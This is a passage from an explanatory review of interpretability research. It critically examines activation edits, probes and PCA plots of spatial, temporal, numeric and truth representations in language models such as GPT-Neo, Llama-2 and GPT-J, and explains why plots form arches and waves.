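Chen and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-Neo's own predictions. They gave the model a city's name and district, followed by "is located in the country of", and edited the layer 12 activation at the last token of the city's name. The table shows the change after 80 steps.

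| Edit | Accuracy | Correct country among the top five | Average score of the correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.012 |
| Away from it | −0.50 | −0.70 | −9.25 |

The improvement is tiny but statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They suspect that more accurate spatial information helped so little because GPT-Neo was already close to its best performance.

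That explanation is hard to reconcile with the size of the drop. Edits that moved the coordinates away from the true location brought accuracy close to zero, so GPT-Neo's original answers must have been right for only about half the cities. If the model computed the country from the coordinates that the probe reads, making them more accurate should have corrected many of the wrong answers, but it produced almost no net improvement.

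The two edits also differ greatly in how far they can move an activation. Suppose the probe is linear, $L$ is the squared error, and each step towards the target removes 5% of the remaining error. After 80 steps, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 0.2 degrees. If the steps go away from the target instead, the error grows by 5% each time and reaches about 500 degrees, which doesn't correspond to any position on Earth. The exact growth depends on the probe and the measure of error, but only the edit towards a target has a natural end point. The edit away from it can therefore produce activations unlike anything the model normally computes.

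The drop could therefore come from general disruption. Chen and colleagues report no random-noise control for the next-word test. They measured only how well the model predicted the correct country and did not record which countries replaced it. A better test would move the model's representation of Tokyo to Argentina by an ordinary distance and check whether the model then completes the sentence with "Argentina". Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size lowers accuracy.

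Chen and colleagues also compared two ways to measure the probe's error. One treats latitude and longitude as flat coordinates, and the other uses distance on a sphere, which avoids Davis's objection that the map has edges in the Pacific. In DeBERTa-v2, edits based on spherical distance raised the country classifier's accuracy by 0.025 more than edits based on flat coordinates. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the real geometry of the Earth. But countries are regions on a sphere, so more accurate distances could help a country classifier whatever the shape of the model's representation.

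### Neurons for places and dates

A neuron reads from the residual stream through one set of weights and writes back to it through another. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for location or date, because these neurons might use the directions on the paper's maps and timelines. The neurons they found responded to many types of entry, and a single one could predict location or date fairly well.

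One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. To test its effect on the output, the model was given prompts stating that a famous work "was written in 19", so that the next token would supply the decade. The neuron was held at a fixed value on every token, and the probabilities of the leading answers were recorded for a range of these values.

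Changing this one neuron could change the model's top prediction for all three works tested: a song, a film and a book. A comparison with nine other neurons from the same layer makes it unlikely that holding just any neuron at an extreme value would have the same effect. The control would be stronger if those neurons wrote to the residual stream with equally large weights, since an unrelated neuron with large weights might also change the answer. Three famous works are too few to estimate an average effect.

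They also set neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where this most increased the loss on the next token. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 2.1 means the probability of the correct token falls to about one-eighth of its previous value.

| Neuron | Largest increase in loss | Where the loss rose most |
|---|---|---|
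| Space, layer 20, no. 7573 | 2.11 | Climate codes, temperatures and seasons |
| Space, layer 20, no. 7423 | 1.97 | Mostly "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in" |
| Time, layer 18, no. 9387 | 2.25 | Mostly titles of songs and albums from around 1990 |
| Time, layer 19, no. 3610 | 1.08 | Mostly titles, and two years |

These lists are surprisingly coherent, given that Gurnee and Tegmark chose the neurons by their weights, but they suggest that the neurons have different effects. One affects descriptions of climate, which varies with latitude, and another affects mentions of Europe. Neither pattern requires a continuous map. The time neuron from the pinning experiment mainly affects titles, and only two of its ten examples involve a year.

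Any neuron has ten contexts where ablating it most harms the model's predictions, and Gurnee and Tegmark report no such lists for control neurons. They call the existence of space and time neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial and temporal features. The pinning result supports this for at least one time feature. But changing a neuron that points roughly along a probe direction doesn't test the direction itself, so these experiments are only indirect evidence that the model uses the axes of the plotted map.

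### Shifting birth years, populations and longitudes

Editing along a numeric direction allows a more specific prediction, because a larger shift should produce a larger number in the answer. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) tested this in Llama-2 and other models with questions about well-known people and places, including their birth years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes.

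For each attribute, they recorded activations at the last token of the name for 1,000 people or places. They then used partial least squares (PLS) to find directions that predict the number in the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This target suits an experiment on outputs, because a probe trained on the true values could miss the value the model represents.

They then added different amounts of each direction to the activations for 100 people or places left out of the fit, in 80 steps covering the range seen in training. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name at once, to keep later layers from undoing the change.

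Llama-2-13B normally gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. Shifts along the fifth PLS direction moved the answer from 1880 at one end to 2012 at the other, in almost perfect order. The first direction best predicts the answer but is not necessarily the best for controlling it, because its effect was less smooth. Shifts one way raised the answer to 1941, but shifts the other way lowered it to 1619 and then raised it to 1815.

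Heinzerling and Inui summarised the edits with the Spearman correlation between the size of the shift and the number in the answer. In Llama-2-13B, it averaged 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. These correlations don't match how well the probes predicted each attribute. PLS predicted elevation much less accurately than longitude, with an $R^2$ of 0.43 compared with at least 0.79, yet edits to elevation were much more reliable.

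The longitude result is the more direct test of the world map, because it measures whether the model's own answers shift as intended. The moderate correlation suggests that the plotted direction has some influence on those answers but is not a precise coordinate.

A high Spearman correlation can make an edit seem more precise than it is. For the German town of Zittau, Llama-2-13B gave a population of 40,000. The first step upwards raised this to 10 million, and later steps produced 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, which Heinzerling and Inui note are familiar figures for the populations of China and the world. The answers are in order, and the correlation is still 0.98, but the model doesn't seem to be treating Zittau as a slightly larger town.

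The edits also affected other attributes. Heinzerling and Inui used the direction for one attribute while asking about another and calculated the same correlation.

| Model | Attribute they meant to change | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born 50 years later should usually have died later too. Birth-year edits also moved the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. But many pairs of attributes are not so closely related, and in the 7B model the side effects are almost as strong as the intended effects. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a general direction from small to large numbers, which it converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. The larger model may combine such a direction with directions for particular attributes.

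A plot coloured by birth year would look the same whether or not the plotted direction is specific to birth years. The side effects of editing along that direction can help to distinguish the two cases, which makes them a more useful control than random noise. A comparison with noise can only show that the edit works better than an arbitrary disturbance.

### Replacing a number with its helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix, a combination of a line and circles, to GPT-J's activations for numbers, then tested whether the model uses it. They ran the model on an addition problem, $a+b$, and then on $a'+b$, which has a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activation at $a'$ with the helix's approximation of the activation for $a$, and measured how much the model's score for the answer to $a+b$ rose. They averaged the results over 100 pairs of problems that the model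 could solve.

For comparison, they also inserted the full original activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. PCA had nine dimensions, like the helix, but used no information about the numbers. The next table gives the average increase at each method's best layer.

| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
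|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Whether $a$ is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the full activation, compared with 73% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in a shuffled order, it had no useful effect, so the result depends on the numbers' real order and not just on the formula's flexibility. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as removing the entire activation.

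Much of the effect comes from the circles. Adding the line from small to large numbers raises the result for addition only from 6.83 to 7.21. The line is the clearest pattern in a plot of PC1, but it seems to matter less for addition than the circles, whose repeating patterns such a plot does not show. This comparison probably understates the line's role, because the circle of period 100 also encodes size and can partly replace the line.

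PCA beats the helix on three of the five further tasks: division, multiplication and solving $x-a=0$. The last task only requires the model to repeat $a$, but the helix achieves just 68% of the full effect, which suggests that it doesn't contain everything GPT-J represents about a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks.

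*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* also traces how GPT-J adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. Later layers combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. At some layers, a helix for $a+b$ with nine coordinates reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. The results were weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which may also use other methods.

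This explains more than showing that a shift changes an answer, because it connects the plotted shape to a calculation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing one point on the character-counting curve with another had similar success.

### Dormant pathways

A change can have exactly the expected effect even if the model normally gets its answer another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. Let $v$ be a direction of length one, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the activations for two inputs. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

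$$x_B^{\text{new}} = x_B + \big(v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B\big)\,v.$$

The activation for B now has A's value along $v$ and is otherwise unchanged. If the output changes to match A's, this suggests that the model uses $v$ to represent the difference between the inputs.

But $v$ could combine two unrelated directions. The activation's value along the first differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that the value along it is the same for both inputs. Patching along $v$ then changes the value along the dormant direction by an amount that depends on the difference along the first.

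They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is zero for every real input. Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves out the third unit. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes 5. The patch seems to work perfectly, but it gives the second unit a value that no real input produces.

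Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 and argue that they are common inside the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. The values there pass through a matrix that maps many directions to zero, so many disconnected directions are available to combine with dormant ones. They think patching in the residual stream is less prone to the problem, and they show a successful example. They also connect the illusion to the puzzling finding that editing a fact in a model's weights can work even in layers that don't seem to store it.

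Marks and Tegmark's truth edits and the helix patches both act on the residual stream, so the objection applies less strongly to them. The mass-mean method also provides some protection, because a direction with the same average value for true and false statements contributes nothing to the difference between their means, so adding that difference can't activate it. This holds only for the kind of statement used to compute the difference. A feature that varies among city statements could still be dormant in translations. Edits along a probe's gradient, such as those to GPT-Neo, lack this protection.

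In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions are probably common but reject the word "illusion". They think these are facts about how networks distribute information, and that researchers should want to discover them.

They also criticise the test Makelov and colleagues used to detect illusions. The test splits a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't, then repeats the patch with only the part that does. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory.

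Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit of the copying network, which both sides agree is genuine. Repeating the patch from input 5 into input 1 with only the part that directly affects the output raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. This is just 20% of the original effect, so the test wrongly rejects the unit.

That figure depends on scaling, because Wu and colleagues left the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one restores the whole effect, but it does the same for the illusory direction, so both pass the test. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network with either scaling. This supports the criticism of the test, but the patch through the dormant unit still doesn't describe how the network normally copies its input.

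Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. In the feed-forward layers, the patches changed the model's choice to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves the original task 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the two names' scores, which can be large without reversing the choice. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores shifted but its answer stayed the same.

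### What a successful edit adds

A successful edit shows that the output can depend on a direction. How much more it establishes depends largely on the comparison.

| Edit | Output measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Truth directions in Llama-2 | TRUE or FALSE | Other training data, including likely text |
| City locations in GPT-Neo | Separate country classifier | Random noise and the opposite edit |
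| City locations in GPT-Neo | Next word | The opposite edit |
| One time neuron in Llama-2-7B | Decade | Nine neurons from the same layer |
| Numeric attributes in Llama-2 | Number in the answer | Directions for other attributes |
| Helix in GPT-J | Score of the correct answer | PCA, polynomial and a shuffled helix |

Comparisons with other meaningful directions are the most informative. The comparison with a direction for likely text weakened the case for a pure truth direction, and comparisons with directions for other attributes revealed a possible general axis of size. Comparisons with random noise would probably not have revealed either problem.

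An edit at one layer may also have little effect even though the model uses the property. The model may hold the same information in other directions, or later layers may compensate for the change. Heinzerling and Inui edited several layers at once because of such self-repair.

Most of these edits test only the answer most closely tied to the direction. If Llama-2 uses a timeline to reason about people's lives, shifting Popper along the birth-year direction should also change its answer about whether he was born before Albert Einstein. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a model's answers to such comparisons depend on where the two people lie along that direction.

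## Why lines, arches and clusters appear

A PCA plot can look orderly for reasons that have little to do with how a model uses the property shown. If vectors change gradually from one item to the next, PCA will usually arrange them along a line or an arch. Vectors for dates, seasons and places tend to change this way because words for neighbouring items occur in similar text. True and false statements form two groups instead of a sequence, so their clusters need a different explanation.

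### An arch from five dates

Suppose a model represents five equally spaced dates with four yes-or-no features, each meaning "later than" a particular moment. The first date has none of these features, the second has one, and the fifth has all four:

$$x_1=(0,0,0,0),\quad x_2=(1,0,0,0),\quad x_3=(1,1,0,0),\quad x_4=(1,1,1,0),\quad x_5=(1,1,1,1).$$

Each step from one date to the next has length one and is perpendicular to every other step, so the squared distance between two dates equals the number of steps between them. PCA gives the following coordinates, up to a scale factor for each row.

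| Component | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Date 5 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 | 65% |
| PC2 | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 18% |

PC1 puts the dates in chronological order, and plotting PC2 against it gives an arch. Each PC2 value in the table is twice the square of the PC1 value, minus one, so the arch doesn't show a second property of the dates. The first and last dates have the same PC2 value even though they are the furthest apart.

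None of the four features is a time axis. If the model had stored the dates as the numbers 1 to 5 along one direction, PC1 would account for all the variance and the plot would have no arch.

The date is still easy to decode. The sum of the four features plus one gives it exactly, and even a probe that uses only PC1 has an $R^2$ of 0.99. A probe can also pass some holdout tests. A ridge probe with a tiny penalty, trained on dates 1, 2, 4 and 5, predicts date 3 correctly because it gives equal weight to the two features that appear between dates 2 and 4. Trained on dates 1 to 4, it gives date 5 the same value as date 4, because the fourth feature never appeared in training and gets no weight. The results from the real probes were roughly similar. Leaving out a single century made little difference, but Barenholtz's probes did badly when he left out a long period at the start of the range.

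A random walk produces the same picture. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random steps are almost at right angles to each other, so the distances follow the same rule as in the example. For a long walk, PC1 explains about 61% of the variance and PC2 about 15%. Colouring the points by step number would give a smooth gradient along an arch, although the steps are meaningless. The order is real, but the plot shows only that consecutive points are similar.

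### Arches and waves in other fields

Geneticists met this problem well before anyone made PCA plots of language models' representations. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts that Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues had interpreted gradients in PCA maps of European genetic variation as traces of ancient population expansions. Novembre and Stephens showed in 2008 that similar gradients can arise without an expansion if people tend to have children with others who live nearby. Later simulations of farmers spreading across Europe often produced gradients at right angles to the direction of the spread, so a gradient can mislead even when an expansion happened.

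*Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* reproduced the effect with simulated populations in a row, where only neighbours exchanged migrants. The components oscillated along the row, later ones faster. *Analysis of Population Structure* compared PCA with two other methods on a similar row. Each method needed two factors, but the other two methods' factors roughly represented the gene frequencies at either end, with the populations in between as mixtures. The waves are therefore one possible description of the data, and PCA produces them because it finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance.

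In neuroscience, Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) makes the same point about recordings over time. Dyer and Kording explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) that PCA produces oscillating components when signals are merely smooth or are shifted copies of one brief signal. They warn that plots of one high-variance component against another often have shapes that seem interpretable.

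These results cast more doubt on the shape of a plot than on the order of its points. A horseshoe of numerals, like the one in ALBERT, is good evidence that numbers close in value have similar vectors, but poor evidence that the model represents numbers on a specially bent curve or that the second component has a meaning of its own.

### Months, years and states from co-occurrence

For language models, a likely source of this gradual change is the text they learn from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes mathematically for static word embeddings. Methods such as Word2Vec approximately learn the main components of a matrix with the entries

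$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

Karkada and colleagues assume that, within a set such as the months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance in time between words $i$ and $j$. March and April would then have the same value as August and September. They call this translation symmetry and prove that it makes every principal component a wave. For the months, which wrap around from December to January, the waves come in pairs with equal variance, and the pair with the longest wavelength arranges the months in a circle. The years don't wrap around, so their first two components form an open curve, and later components add ripples.

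They also calculate how much variance each wave gets. If $M_{ij}$ falls off with distance $\Delta$ as $e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$, the variance of a wave with frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}.$$

The first principal components are therefore slow waves, so a plot of the first two looks smooth. The squared distance between two embeddings is $2(1-e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$, or about $2\Delta/\sigma$ when $\Delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$. The five-date example, in which squared distance equals the gap in time, is an example of this small-$\Delta$ case.

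To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They estimated the range $\sigma$ from the word counts, and the predicted curves closely matched the embeddings for months and for the years 1700 to 2020. The curve for years deviates from the prediction with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia discusses them at length. "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb.

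The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, formed similar shapes, with some deviations. The tokeniser splits a year into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the names of US states, the first component (PC1) mostly separated names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest, so one axis of a plot of PC1 against PC2 would have mostly shown tokenisation. Karkada and colleagues left PC1 out, and the components after it varied gradually across the map.

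The theory also covers linear probes. A probe can approximate a straight timeline by adding waves, much as a Fourier series does, and each faster wave improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error. The bound eventually halves when the number of components doubles for a timeline or quadruples for a map. This offers another explanation for why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed only a few components to put places in order but many more for accurate coordinates. The extra components may have supplied the faster waves instead of converting the model's own coordinates into degrees.

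Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence about which months are close together by setting every month–month entry of the matrix to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle, in the right order. The order survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the theory, the variance due to the season grows with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects it.

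This experiment is good evidence that word statistics cause the circle in word embeddings. The evidence for language models is weaker, because the proofs don't cover them and nobody retrained Gemma on altered text. PCA would also find the slow waves in Gemma's activations under almost any account in which nearby states have similar activations. For the states, Karkada and colleagues compared the maps and chose the range of the similarity by eye. They acknowledge that language models also use context, which the theory leaves out. For example, the months form a better circle in later layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

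A similarity between numbers that only falls with distance can't explain the short periods of the number helix. Those periods must come from some feature of numerals that repeats every ten, such as the last digit.

### Distances along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask what distance means on such curves in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as years on a line or dates on a circle, and make two assumptions. First, each value corresponds to exactly one representation, a unit vector, and small changes in the value produce small changes in the vector. Second, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values.

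Two vectors of length one have a squared distance of two minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small step, this gives

$$\|v-v'\|^2 = 2-2g(d^2)\approx -2g'(0)\,d^2,$$

so every short step along the curve is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives their theorem, which is that lengths along the curve match lengths in the concept, apart from a constant factor. The theorem does not apply to straight-line distances through the space or to positions on PC1, which are what people usually read from a plot.

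Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's representations of the years 1900 to 1999. They estimated distances along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. The years were almost perfectly in order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99, but consecutive years were further apart late in the century than early in it. The distances fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues measured time as the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

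They chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the close fit is only moderate evidence for it. The theorem can't be used to identify the right scale, because every smooth curve has a scale on which equal distances correspond to equal lengths along the curve. A good fit also wouldn't show that there is a single time coordinate. In the five-date example, the route from date 1 to date 5 through the dates in between has length 4, which matches the number of steps, but the direct distance is only 2.

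Modell and colleagues also suggest why a curve might be useful. A linear operation on a straight time axis can only stretch or shift the year. On a curve through several dimensions, linear operations can also compute other functions of the year, such as one that is high in the 1960s and low before and after. These extra functions might help with prediction. Karkada and colleagues instead show how a curve can arise in word embeddings from the data alone.

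### Fitting the curve as well as the axes

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turns this idea into a method called the Manifold Probe. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year $z$. The Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year the activations encode best. It looks for a smooth function $f$ and weights $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\big)^2,$$

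plus penalties that keep the weights small and the function smooth. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise $f=0$ would fit perfectly. The probe then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A regression of the activations on these functions gives each one a direction, and together they trace a curve for time or a curved sheet for space.

Modell applied the probe to Llama-2-7B with two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, keeping 29,503 works released from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. The best function for time was almost the year itself, so the straight timeline is close to the most decodable feature. The best function for space had a higher $R^2$ on held-out places than either latitude or longitude, so the axes of the published map are not the most decodable directions for location in this model.

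He also rotated the leading functions so that each would be close to zero over most of its range. The five time functions then roughly separated the decades, with $R^2$ values from 0.34 to 0.44, and many of the 32 space functions each corresponded to a single state. But the rotation favours localised functions, and adding smooth waves in the right proportions can also produce a bump over one decade, so these results don't show that Llama has separate features for decades or states. Before the rotation, the same functions would have suggested a continuous curve.

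To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell gave it prompts about the release years of 1,400 songs, films and books. At the last token of each title, he added a multiple of the curve's vector for a target year, then measured the probability of an answer within two years of that target. The effect peaked around layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and disappeared by layer 20. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year, except for targets in the 1950s, so the edits didn't simply disrupt it.

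The answers moved towards many different target years, so this test is more specific than one that only pushes a date earlier or later. However, Modell doesn't compare the curve with a straight time direction. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model uses something in these three dimensions, but it doesn't show whether the bends matter.

### How a truth direction could help prediction

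Pretraining doesn't reward a language model for marking sentences true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that the model learns to do so because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to appear after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled how certain each event was. About 2% of the events with a definite label were labelled false. In pairs of events from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. This is only indirect support, because the labels concern whether an event happened, and an article about two cancelled strikes would contain two false events even if every sentence in it were true.

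Their artificial data isolate the idea. Each example has a subject, its attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a share $\rho$ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A network that knows the capitals should predict "Tokyo" confidently after "France, Paris", but spread its bets after "France, Lima". With many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is true saves

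$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits on the last prediction. The saving is 1 bit if half the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

In the simplest version of the network, the attention layer adds the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts the one that appears in the text. It makes a similar comparison between the subject in the text and the one that belongs with the attribute. These terms largely cancel when the pair is true but remain when it is false, so false pairs produce longer vectors. Transformers then normalise the vectors (scale them to a standard length), which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction.

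Suppose every vector has a shared component of length 1, and a false pair adds four leftover terms, also of length 1 and all at right angles to it and to each other. The vector then has length 1 for a true pair and $\sqrt5$ for a false one. After scaling to length 1, the shared component is 1 for the true pair and 0.45 for the false pair. The shared direction, which contained no information about truth before scaling, now separates the two classes. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this network the classes are linearly separable at the first attribute only with normalisation. The network benefits because the scaling also makes its next prediction more confident after a true pair.

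When all the parts of a one-layer network were trained on data in which 99% of examples were true, the network memorised the attributes within 1,000 batches, but true and false became linearly separable only after about 7,500. Separation still appeared with 99.9% true examples, but not when every example was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two phases. Each transformer was trained on one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment can't explain why truth directions transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary.

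Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether a full-sized model is sensitive to earlier falsehoods. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer in a third sentence less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences tended to raise that probability again. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that Llama learned its truth direction for the reason the theory proposes, and Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably one of several.

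In the artificial data, a statement counts as true only if it pairs a subject with the attribute that most often follows it. A direction learned this way would reflect how common a pairing is in the training text, so a widespread misconception would fall on the true side.

### Why easy features take up more variance

All these theories explain how a property can get a direction or a curve, but not how much variance it gets. Lampinen and colleagues found that the amount depends partly on how simple the feature is and how early a network learns it. They trained a small network to report an easy feature and a hard one. It got both right, but the easy feature accounted for over ten times as much variance.

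Ravfogel and colleagues' networks memorised associations first, so if language models have the same bias, close association should tend to take up more variance than truth. This could help explain why the most prominent direction in a small Qwen model was one that reverses under negation. The model need not have relied more on association than on truth, however. In GPT-J, for example, the line on PC1 seems to matter less for addition than the circles, which are less visible.
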